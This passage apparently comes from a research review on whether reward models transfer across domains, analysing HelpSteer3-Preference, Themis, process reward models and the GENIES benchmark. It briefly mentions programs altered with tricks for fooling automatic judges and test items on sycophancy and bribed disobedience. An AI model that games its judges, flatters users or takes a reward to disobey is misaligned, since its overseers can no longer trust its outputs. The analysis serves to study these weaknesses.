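Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to a full transfer experiment in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected 40,476 human comparisons in four subsets: General (18,638), STEM (4,918), Code (8,857) and Multilingual (8,063). Three to five people judged each pair. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, and Code annotators needed software engineering experience. The researchers then trained scalar reward models on different subsets, starting each from the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

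The first four columns of scores are RM-Bench categories.

| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.9% | 79.8% | 63.1% | 93.5% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 70.9% | 79.9% | 68.5% | 94.3% | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 67.3% | 71.4% | 65.5% | 89.8% | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 86.2% | 82.4% | 66.8% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 69.4% |
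| General, STEM and Code | 75.4% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 90.4% | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The Multilingual subset covers 13 languages other than English, and Chinese makes up 30% of it. Annotators had instructions to skip unsafe requests in every subset and programming tasks in every subset except Code. The Multilingual subset is therefore mostly ordinary conversation. It may include some mathematics, but it shouldn't include programming.

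Even so, the model trained on it did slightly better on RM-Bench's code items than the Code model, as did the STEM model, which was also trained without programming tasks. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, the Code model scored lowest of the four at 54.8%, against 59.5% each for General and Multilingual and 66.7% for STEM. These tests are small. The JudgeBench coding scores are all consistent with a set of 42 pairs, in which case the Code and STEM models differ by only five pairs. A new set of items could change the order, but there is no sign that training on code helped the model judge code.

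Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their code training data and the code benchmarks apply different standards. They asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while both benchmarks count only correctness. The chosen responses in the Code subset were also 19.4% longer on average than the rejected ones. The Code model scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the right answer is more elaborate. This was the highest score of any model in the study, but the Code model scored only 52.2% on the hard comparisons.

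This also complicates the CodeScaler result, in which training on Zhu and colleagues' code pairs, labeled by running tests, was accompanied by a gain in math. The model trained on the human-labeled Code subset had the lowest RM-Bench math score of the four subset models, at least eight points below the others. But on JudgeBench's math pairs, which don't systematically vary style, the same model scored 83.9%, slightly above the other three. Its low RM-Bench math score therefore probably comes from a preference for elaborate answers, not an inability to judge math.

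Style also explains the Multilingual model's lead over the model trained on General, STEM and Code, which the paper calls the English model.

| RM-Bench comparison | Multilingual | English | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.5% | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| Normal | 85.4% | 85.7% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 80.0% | 71.1% | 52.2% |

The three models score within four points of one another when style is equal, but up to 28 points apart when it favors the wrong answer. The English and Multilingual models score 84.6% and 84.7% when both answers are short, but 59.8% and 78.3% when the wrong answer is longer. On JudgeBench, the English model scores higher than the Multilingual model, at 73.7% to 69.4%.

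This difference probably comes from the training pairs. Chosen responses were only 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the Multilingual subset, compared with 8.7% in General and 10.6% in STEM. It's less clear why the length gap is smaller in Multilingual. A different company managed the Multilingual annotators, who gave fewer strong preferences, and the prompts came from an older collection than those in General and STEM. Any of these could explain the smaller gap, which may have little to do with the kind of task.

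Changing the dataset can matter as much as changing the domain. The same team trained another reward model from the same starting point on HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier general-purpose collection that also left out programming. It scored 74.1% on RM-Bench math, 5.7 points below the General model. A similar gap between a chat-trained and a code-trained model, for example, therefore isn't strong evidence of a difference between domains.

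The safety scores are high for every subset, even though annotators had removed unsafe requests from all of them. AceCodeRM-7B, an earlier reward model specialized in code, likewise scored 89.9% on RM-Bench safety in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The underlying chat models had probably already learned when to refuse. The Code model's 89.8% is therefore not good evidence of transfer from code to safety, and it could even be a decline from the accuracy before preference training. The study doesn't report that earlier accuracy for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so its results can be used to rank the sources but not to tell how much the model learned from any of them.

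The choice of source mattered less for generative reward models, which write an assessment before scoring. These models were trained from a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned step by step. The Multilingual and English versions both scored 74.7% on RM-Bench code. On math they scored 91.9% and 92.7%, respectively, and the gap in chat shrank from 10.8 points to 3.6. Perhaps a model that works out the answer first relies less on patterns specific to its preference data. But the starting model and training method changed along with the form of the output, so this comparison can't confirm that. The English version also still scored higher on JudgeBench coding, 85.7% to 73.8%, a difference of about five pairs.

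### Five standards of good code

If "code" means different things in two datasets, a single code score hides the difference. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tests five criteria separately: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Its benchmark has about 8,900 preference pairs in eight programming languages. Some pairs come from existing collections of buggy and fixed programs, or slow and fast ones. Others come from GitHub and compare a file before and after a change that developers had accepted. Several language models had to agree that the change served a single purpose, such as closing a security hole.

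More than half of the pairs test correctness, but only 289 test memory use, so a difference of two or three points on memory means little. The table shows five of the roughly 50 reward models tested.

| Reward model | Specialty | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B | Math | 84.8% | 61.7% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 56.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Math | 77.4% | 59.3% | 55.6% | 53.2% | 55.5% |
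| AceCodeRM-7B | Code | 82.5% | 55.5% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| CodeScaler-8B | General, then code | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 73.3% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | General | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

AceMath-72B, a reward model for mathematics, is almost as good as the best general models at judging whether a program works. On the other four criteria, its accuracy is close to chance. This makes sense if its training taught it to look for errors in reasoning, since a program can be free of errors and still be slow, unreadable or easy to attack. AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model for code that was trained on only one criterion, has nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, and in this test it does no better than AceMath-72B on the other criteria.

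General reward models do much better than the specialists on the four criteria other than correctness. Athene-RM-70B, for example, scored between 67% and 78% on them. Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable on these criteria, which is fair for the specialists but too harsh for some of the general models.

Paul and colleagues interpret the math models' results as positive transfer from mathematics, limited to correctness in algorithmic code. AceMath-72B's score of 84.8% is not enough to show this. A general reward model of the same size, built on WorldPM, which was trained on forum votes, scored 86.0%, and AceMath's underlying language model may have been able to identify working code before it was trained on any math preferences. A better test is to compare a reward model before and after further training on a single domain. The benchmark includes two versions of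 InternLM2-7B-Reward that other developers fine-tuned, one on math and one on code, as well as CodeScaler and the Skywork models it was trained from. The table shows how much each model's score differs from that of its starting model, in percentage points.

| Extra training | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, InternLM2 7B | −1.6 | −1.2 | −4.5 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
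| Code, InternLM2 7B | +0.5 | −1.3 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Code, CodeScaler 8B | +0.2 | −3.4 | +0.7 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Code, CodeScaler 4B | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Code, CodeScaler 1.7B | −1.5 | −2.5 | +0.7 | −1.4 | −4.0 |

Math training made the InternLM2 model slightly worse at judging whether code works, which counts against the transfer that AceMath's score seemed to show. But this is only one model, and the drop could come from a weak math dataset rather than a conflict between the domains.

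Training on code didn't reliably make reward models better at judging correctness either, and it made them slightly worse at judging speed, readability and security in every case. These losses would be expected if training on pass-or-fail labels shifted the score toward one feature and away from others that the general model had been using.

The extra training that raised CodeScaler's RM-Bench code score by 3.3 points did not improve its correctness score on *Themis*. This may be because of who wrote the programs. CodeScaler trained on Python programs written by a language model, and GPT-4o wrote RM-Bench's solutions, but human programmers wrote most of the correctness pairs in *Themis*. The programming language doesn't explain the result, since CodeScaler also scored slightly below its parent on the Python pairs (76.5% against 77.7%, across all criteria).

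The code training did help in another of Paul and colleagues' tests, which used correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks for fooling automatic judges. The Skywork 8B model judged 57.7% of the Python pairs correctly, and CodeScaler judged 75.4% correctly. The gains were almost as large in C++ (from 56.8% to 73.3%) and Java (from 56.8% to 71.7%). So CodeScaler seems to have become harder to mislead without becoming better at finding ordinary bugs in human-written code. That would also explain why its RM-Bench gains were largest in the hard comparisons, including those outside code.

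### Training on one criterion and testing on the others

Paul and colleagues also trained their own reward models, called Themis-RM, first on more than 110,000 general preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness and relevance, then on more than 350,000 code preferences, each labeled with the criterion it illustrates. In one experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on preferences about a single criterion and tested it on all five. The results cover every pairing of training and test criteria, but all five criteria are for judging code.

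| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | **90.3%** | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Speed | 74.9% | **82.7%** | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Memory | 70.0% | 67.8% | **83.7%** | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Readability | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | **71.1%** | 67.7% |
| Security | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | **87.3%** |

The highest score in each column is on the diagonal, so matching the training criterion to the test criterion always helped. For speed, the advantage over the next best source was 15 points. Most speed pairs contain two working programs that differ in running time, so a model trained to detect bugs has little basis for choosing between them.

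According to Paul and colleagues, training on correctness carries over to the other criteria better than the reverse. They attribute this to developers often changing what a program does while improving it in some other way. For example, a security fix may make a program reject input that it used to accept. A model trained on correctness could detect that change and pick the right version without having learned anything about security. This explanation fits the model's score of 75.6% on security, its highest on any criterion other than correctness.

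The table gives only weak support for the asymmetry, however. The correctness model averages 66.7% on the other four criteria, while the models trained on those criteria average 75.0% on correctness. But correctness may be easier to judge, so a fairer comparison is how far each model scores below the one trained on the criterion being tested. The correctness model falls short by 14.5 points on average across the other four criteria, and the other four models fall short by an average of 15.3 points on correctness. The correctness model's gap is smaller than the reverse for memory and readability, about the same for security, and larger for speed. The correctness model has the highest average over the whole benchmark, 78.6% against 73.4% for the next best, but more than half of the benchmark tests correctness.

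As with HelpSteer3-Preference, a starting score is missing. These models presumably also went through the general first stage, which by itself may account for much of their accuracy on criteria they didn't train on. Skywork's 8B model, which never trained on criterion-labeled code, scored 75.1% on readability, four points more than the model trained only on readability.

Training on all five criteria together gave a higher score on every criterion than training on that criterion alone. Readability improved most, from 71.1% to 86.1%. Part of this improvement comes from telling the model which criterion to apply. In about 65% of the second-stage examples, an instruction before the prompt named and explained a single criterion. The rest listed all the criteria or gave none. The model averaged 89.8% when the relevant criterion was named at test time and 88.2% when all of them were listed. A version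 trained without these instructions averaged 87.9%.

The instructions again helped readability most, adding about four points over the version trained without them. When one response is faster and the other easier to read, a reward model that outputs a single number has to favor one quality, and the instruction determines which. But the version without instructions was only two points behind overall, so most of Themis-RM's advantage over earlier models must have another source, most likely training on examples of all five criteria.

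### Tested and untested pairs of domains

The table shows which source and target combinations these experiments cover. "Before and after" means the same reward model also has a score from before the extra training. "Between sources" means researchers compared models that shared a starting point but were trained on different sources, without a score for the starting point.

| Source | Chat | Code | Math | Safety |
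|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | – | Between sources | Between sources | Between sources |
| Code | Before and after | – | Before and after | Before and after |
| Math | None | Before and after | – | None |
| Safety | None | None | None | – |

All the before-and-after results come from reward models that had already learned general preferences before specialized training. They can show whether that training improves or damages a model's existing judgment, but not whether a model could learn to judge one domain from preferences in another.

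The closest evidence on transfer from chat to math is the HelpSteer3 model trained on the General subset, which scored 79.8% on RM-Bench math, against 79.9% for the STEM model. These scores don't establish that chat preferences are as good as technical ones for judging mathematics, because the General subset may contain some mathematics, the STEM subset covers much more than mathematics, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct may have scored near 80% before this training. In the other direction, the reward model trained on votes from a mathematics forum, described earlier, did well on chat, but it also has no starting score for comparison.

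None of these experiments trained a reward model only on safety preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed unsafe requests from their data, and the security criterion in *Themis* concerns programs with vulnerabilities, not requests that a model should refuse. We therefore don't know whether a reward model trained only to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones would get better or worse at judging a proof. The HelpSteer3 design could answer most of these questions if it added the accuracy of the starting model, a subset with only mathematics and a subset with only safety requests.

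## Do models trained to check mathematical reasoning work outside mathematics?

Process reward models score each step of a solution, and most are trained on mathematics. A program can check the final answer to most mathematics problems, which makes it easy to label many solutions. If training on those labels taught a model to check reasoning in general, developers could also use it to check programs, legal arguments or medical diagnoses.

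### How developers train a process reward model

A process reward model usually starts as a language model with a new output layer, like a scalar reward model. It reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, then outputs a probability p that this step is correct. The training data give each step a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The loss for one step is

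loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the model gives a step a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the step is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong. Developers often discard everything after the first error, because it's hard to say whether a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong. Each label applies to one step rather than a pair of responses, so these scores don't have the arbitrary offsets of Bradley-Terry scores.

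Step labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 labeled steps in mathematics solutions. The labels in Math-Shepherd, another mathematics collection, are generated automatically. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often those completions reach the known answer. Developers can also ask a language model to find the first error.

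*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to label solutions in 14 subjects, including law and history. The model was given the correct answer to each question and definitions of good and bad steps. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its "correct" labels and 70% of its "incorrect" ones. Without the answers and definitions, agreement with the "correct" labels fell to 7%. Even a large model needed this help to produce usable labels outside mathematics.

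### From step scores to a choice of solution

The usual way to use a process reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores every step, and a rule combines each solution's step scores into one number. The solution with the highest number is selected. Common rules take the minimum, the product, the average or the last score. Different rules can select different solutions, as in this invented example.

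| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The minimum selects B, because A contains the most doubtful step. The product selects A, because every extra step scored below 1 lowers the product. If B had only two steps, its product would be 0.64 and B would narrowly win.

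In practice, it makes little difference whether the minimum or the product is used. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on solutions from five language models, with 16 solutions per question. The share of questions answered correctly never differed by more than half a percentage point. The average did worse than the minimum, by up to 2.5 points.

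Weighted majority voting instead adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose three solutions reach 12 and score 0.2 each, while two reach 15 and score 0.5 and 0.4. A plain vote selects 12, but the weighted vote selects 15, by 0.9 to 0.6. If the reward model gives every solution about the same score, the weighted vote matches the plain one. So if weighted voting is only as accurate as plain voting, the scores added no useful information.

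### From mathematics to code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the best-known positive result in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained two process reward models from the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B. They trained the mathematics model on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, keeping only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. For the code model, they took problems from three programming collections and had language models write and label the solutions.

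Both reward models then chose among candidate programs on four coding benchmarks. The two Qwen2.5-Coder models each generated eight candidates per problem, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, generated four. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Programs written by | Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Majority vote | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
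| | Math reward model | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| | Code reward model | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Majority vote | 85.8 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 59.4 |
| | Math reward model | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
| | Code reward model | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Majority vote | 86.8 | 76.0 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| | Math reward model | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| | Code reward model | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

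The math model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the code model in two, and they tied in two. Averaged over all twelve, the math model reached 63.6%, the code model 62.6% and majority voting 60.8%. The gap between the two reward models is small. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, the math model led by three to six problems.

The study gives no score for Qwen2.5-72B before this training, so the two reward models may have similar scores because neither learned much from the training. The labels also differed in quality, since people wrote some of the mathematics labels and language models wrote all the code labels. A code model trained on better labels might have scored higher than the mathematics model.

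### Which responses the reward model favors

Chen and colleagues also looked for a reason why the math model worked on code. They ran mathematics and code responses through a reference language model and calculated a number for each of its weights:

A_i = |θ_i × ∂F/∂θ_i|

Here θ_i is the weight and ∂F/∂θ_i is the rate at which the model's output F changes with it. The number estimates how much the output depends on that weight when the model processes a particular response. Two responses count as similar if the model's outputs for them depend on the same weights to a similar degree.

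Without selection by a reward model, the similarity between mathematics and code responses was 26.75. It rose to 29.07 when the reward model selected only the mathematics responses, to 29.42 when it selected only the code responses, and to 30.95 when it selected both. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with similar reasoning patterns in both domains. For example, they report higher scores for solutions that include a pause to rethink.

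The results are consistent with that account, but also with simpler ones. Correct solutions may resemble one another more than faulty ones do, so choosing programs by running unit tests would also raise the similarity. Selecting responses in only one of the two domains produced more than half of the total increase. The selected mathematics responses were closer even to code responses that no reward model had selected, so the effect may come from removing unusual responses rather than from matching a shared pattern of reasoning.

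### Law, biology and philosophy

Zeng and colleagues tested process reward models trained on mathematics on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They used about 150 questions from each of 14 subjects and had Llama 3.1 8B write the solutions. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from weighted voting over plain voting with 16 solutions. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were both trained on PRM800K. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K after further training on 84,098 labeled solutions from all 14 subjects.

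| Subject | Plain vote | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 62.4% | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

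With 150 questions, 0.3 points is about half a question, so the math-trained models barely helped in law, philosophy and history, though they did no harm. With best-of-N selection, which ignores the votes, they failed to beat plain voting in any subject outside mathematics, even physics and chemistry.

VersaPRM's training included up to 500 law questions, so its gain of 7.9 points in law isn't transfer. The gain shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can help choose between legal arguments once it has been trained on labeled examples.

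To test whether the extra training had only taught VersaPRM the format of MMLU-Pro questions, Zeng and colleagues trained one version on the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The version trained on the random sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects helped in addition to any benefit from learning the format.

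### Logic problems that need no special knowledge

A math-trained model could fail in law simply because it doesn't know the law. Logic puzzles are a better test, since the problem itself supplies the necessary facts. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems and had three people mark the first error in each. In deductive, inductive, abductive and analogical problems, annotators attributed none of the errors to missing or false outside knowledge and classified between 81% and 95% as faulty inferences.

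Sun and colleagues tested 13 process reward models, 11 of them trained only on mathematics. The models were far worse at finding errors in science and logic than in mathematics, and tended to overlook errors. A model that gives nearly every step in an unfamiliar subject a high score would also produce the negligible voting gains that Zeng and colleagues found.

Part of the drop may come from harder test items, since general-purpose language models also did worse outside mathematics. The *LSR-Ben* solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark Sun and colleagues used for comparison, and a longer solution has more places where the first error could be. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the reward models' failures in logic.

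Transfer in the opposite direction is also weak. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a model on synthetic logic problems and tested it on ProcessBench, where a high F1 score requires accuracy on both faulty and correct solutions. The model's F1 score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Because the experiment includes a starting score, it shows that the training helped. But the final score is still low, and some of the gain may come from learning how to do the task at all.

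### Scoring steps or scoring the whole solution

Zeng and colleagues tested only scalar process reward models. Lee and colleagues compared outcome and process models, each in a scalar version and a generative version that writes out a check before scoring. There was reason to expect the generative process model to do well, because *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that one trained on as few as 8,000 written checks beat scalar process models trained on far more data.

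As in earlier work, the scalar process model generally beat the scalar outcome model on mathematics, and the generative models did better still. Lee and colleagues then trained all four designs on the same 14 subjects as VersaPRM. The next table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly with best-of-16 selection.

| Solutions written by | Majority vote | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
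|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative outcome model was best every time, by two to five points, but it takes over 100 times as long per solution as a scalar model. The other three designs were nearly equal on average. With 16 solutions to choose from, the generative process model was about as good as the scalar models. Lee and colleagues describe it as uncompetitive, which is true compared with the generative outcome model.

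This comparison shows that the advantage of scoring steps, which researchers had established mainly on mathematics, did not hold across a wider range of subjects. It doesn't measure transfer from mathematics, because these models were trained on the subjects they were tested on.

Lee and colleagues put this down partly to length. A process model that treats a solution as failed after its first error can't give credit when the solution later corrects itself. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain an error but still reach the right answer, and process models did especially badly on these. Longer solutions also give the model more chances to misjudge a step. Under the product rule, the logarithm of the total score is the sum of the logarithms of the step scores, so errors in the step scores add up. For a solution of T steps, the paper proves that

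expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the minimum average variance of the error per step. The term 2kρ allows for errors at most k steps apart to partly cancel out, and ρ limits how strongly any two can cancel. The bound on an outcome model's error doesn't grow with T, but only because the proof assumes that the error's variance doesn't grow with T. The theorem explains how step errors can accumulate, but it doesn't show that outcome models avoid the problem.

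The measurements support the length explanation more for the generative process model than for the scalar one. Across subjects, the generative model's advantage over majority voting shrank as solutions got longer, with a correlation of −0.61. For the scalar model, the correlation was −0.06, practically zero.

The training labels were another likely cause. Lee and colleagues added false step labels to PRM800K and found that the scalar process model was very sensitive to them. The generative process model tolerated the false labels but lost training data to filtering. Its training set includes a written check only if the check's step verdicts match the labels, and checks of long solutions rarely do. Only 28% of the checks passed, compared with 51% for the generative outcome model. Relaxing the filter raised the share to 45.5% but improved accuracy by only about half a point, so lost data can't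 explain much of the gap.

### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested transfer between domains with the baseline that most of these studies lack. They studied agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools or talking to someone. Their model, Precog-RM, predicts whether an agent's attempt will succeed. A fixed text encoder turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network combines these lists into one point per attempt. For each new task, Precog-RM receives a few attempts labeled as successes or failures. It bases its prediction on whether a new attempt's point is closer to the average of the successes or the average of the failures.

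The score is the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure on the same task, so guessing gives 0.5. All the test tasks were new to the model.

| Network trained on | Customer service | Function calling | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| The other two benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
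| Nothing (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

A model trained on other benchmarks scored 0.816 on customer service, but a network with random weights scored 0.829, so the 0.816 is not evidence of successful transfer. Training on other benchmarks made predictions worse in every case, and more training seemed to make them worse still. In a smaller experiment with a single run per setting, scores on unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 0.740 with no training to 0.716 after 800 rounds, 0.687 after 4,000 and 0.661 after 8,000. This pattern is consistent with Le and colleagues' hypothesis that training on one source pulls a model away from broadly useful features.

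Precog-RM did transfer between agents. Networks trained on attempts by two language models averaged 0.835 on attempts by a third, against about 0.86 when the training data included the third model's attempts. Gill and colleagues' results therefore depended much more on the kind of task than on which model attempted it.

The result only partly applies to process reward models, because Precog-RM's trainable network has two layers and no pretraining, while a process reward model is fine-tuned from a large language model that already has some knowledge of law and programming.

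### General checking ability or similar tasks?

Mathematics and programming problems both often require exact, step-by-step work in which one mistake ruins the result. The coding datasets that Chen and colleagues trained on also consist largely of algorithmic puzzles. The math model beat majority voting by an average of 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench, which both contain many such puzzles. Its average lead was 1.3 points on BigCodeBench, where programs mostly have to call existing software libraries correctly.

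The results in other subjects also fit the idea that these models learned to check calculations. The science problems in *LSR-Ben* come from MMLU-Pro, so its error labels suggest which mistakes are common in each subject. Calculation errors made up 47% of the errors in chemistry, 18% in physics, 5% in biology and 3% in computer science. Math-trained models helped in physics and usually in chemistry, but did little in biology and computer science. The match is rough, because the models helped more in physics than in chemistry, even though calculation errors made up a larger share in chemistry. Still, a general ability to check reasoning should have helped in computer science too, especially if that ability extends to code.

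*Themis* points the same way, since a math reward model there judged functional correctness well but was close to chance on security and readability.

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They gave the 14-subject training to LlamaPRM800K, which had already learned to check mathematics, and to Llama 3.1 8B, the plain model it came from. LlamaPRM800K did better on mathematics, but its earlier training gave it no noticeable advantage in the non-mathematical subjects.

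## Is it a sense of quality that carries over, or surface cues?

The math-trained models in the previous section seem to have carried over skill at checking calculations rather than a general ability to check reasoning. Scalar reward models may likewise do well in a new domain by relying on a surface cue, such as familiar wording, that is more common in good responses in both domains. Testing for this requires pairs of responses in which the worse one has the cue.

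### Sixty-nine changes of task

In 2023, Clymer and colleagues paired source datasets with target datasets in 69 combinations, called distribution shifts, and gathered 15 of the hardest into a benchmark named GENIES.

Six categories of shift are large changes, such as from Python programming to US history, from easy problems to hard ones, from English to Spanish, or from a history question to the same material in a work of fiction. For the rejected responses in these categories, the researchers had ChatGPT write answers that failed to follow the instruction but were hard to recognize as bad. Two more categories contain probing shifts, in which a plausible but mistaken rule leads to the wrong choice. Some test for human-like failings such as flattery, and others for reliance on surface cues such as length.

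Clymer and colleagues built the reward models from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, using sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They added a new scoring layer to each model and tuned the model on about 650 source examples with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

### Elicitation and a worked example

Their basic measure, elicitation, is S / T, where S is a model's accuracy on the target after training on the source and T is its accuracy after training on the target itself. It estimates what fraction of the pairs the model is able to judge are judged correctly after training on the source. Differential elicitation is the (S − Z) / T measure from the first section. Z is the accuracy of always picking the more predictable response, the one with the higher average log-probability per token under the language model.

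After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B judged 84% of the US history pairs correctly, and its elicitation was 87%. T must therefore have been about 97%, since 0.84 / 0.97 is 0.87. The benchmark's results also make it possible to estimate Z. For US history, random guessing has a differential elicitation of −17%:

(0.50 − Z) / 0.97 = −0.17, so Z ≈ 0.67

Choosing the more predictable answer would thus get about two thirds of the history pairs right. The Python-trained model's differential elicitation is therefore (0.84 − 0.67) / 0.97, or about 18%. Training on Python helped with history, but it accounts for only about half of the model's 34-point lead over guessing.

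### Items where the familiar answer is wrong

Clymer and colleagues thought even this kind of gain was misleading, because models trained on the same sources did badly on probing items. The table shows some of the combinations they tested.

| Source | What the right response does | More predictable response | Trained on source | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Avoids a common misconception | 40.7% | 58.8% | 93.9% |
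| Code | Gives a wrong answer on request | 18.4% | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| US history | Is unhelpful on request | 13.8% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Math | Obeys despite a reward for disobeying | 48.3% | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoids a typical human slip in logic | 36.8% | 13.2% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoids sycophancy | 51.6% | 94.4% | 96.8% |

Across the eight such combinations the paper lists, the source-trained models averaged 48% accuracy, the predictability rule 44% and the target-trained models 97%. The language model could make these distinctions, but training on code, history or puzzles usually didn't teach it to. Clymer and colleagues chose the combinations to illustrate failure, so 48% is not an estimate of typical accuracy.

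A simplified version of the reward items asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, even though capitals would earn $100. Clymer and colleagues report that models trained on general instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient answers to such prompts. They suggest that the models had learned to recognize how a person on the internet would respond, which might be to take the money. But the benchmark's figures support only the weaker claim that a model trained this way did not reliably favor either obedience or the bribe, since it scored about 50% on the reward items, the same as guessing.

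### Why the models resembled a predictability rule

Across the 69 shifts, a trained model's accuracy on the target correlated at 0.7 with the accuracy of the predictability rule. The trained model chose the same response as the rule in 70% of target pairs and the correct response in 66%. Two judges that were each right 66% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 55% of pairs.

This is surprising because a reward model has no built-in tendency to favor predictable text. Its scoring layer starts with random weights, and reversing every label in the training data would reverse the scores.

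Difficulty doesn't explain the overlap. Models trained on the target did well in almost every case, and their accuracy was almost uncorrelated with that of the source-trained models (correlation below 0.07).

The models might instead have learned predictability as a surface cue. Bad answers tend to be harder to predict because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In the source data for the large task changes, the more predictable response was the preferred one 78% of the time. If the models had learned to prefer the more predictable response everywhere, those whose source data best fitted that rule should have had the most overlap with its mistakes on the targets. But the correlation between fit and overlap was only 0.2.

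Clymer and colleagues then trained on sources where the more predictable response was usually wrong. A model that relied on predictability should have learned to avoid predictable text, and so done badly on targets where the more predictable response was usually right. They saw no correlation in either direction. This is evidence against the simple explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the sources were narrow and had other giveaways, such as the same words appearing in many of the preferred responses in some sources.

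Clymer and colleagues suggest that training most easily picks up features that are common in pretraining text. That text includes a great deal of writing by helpful, agreeable people, so preference training may tie the score to how much a response sounds like such a person instead of to whether it follows its instruction. Such writing is also predictable, so the score would correlate with predictability without depending on it. They call their evidence for this explanation weak.

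### Larger models and other ways of training

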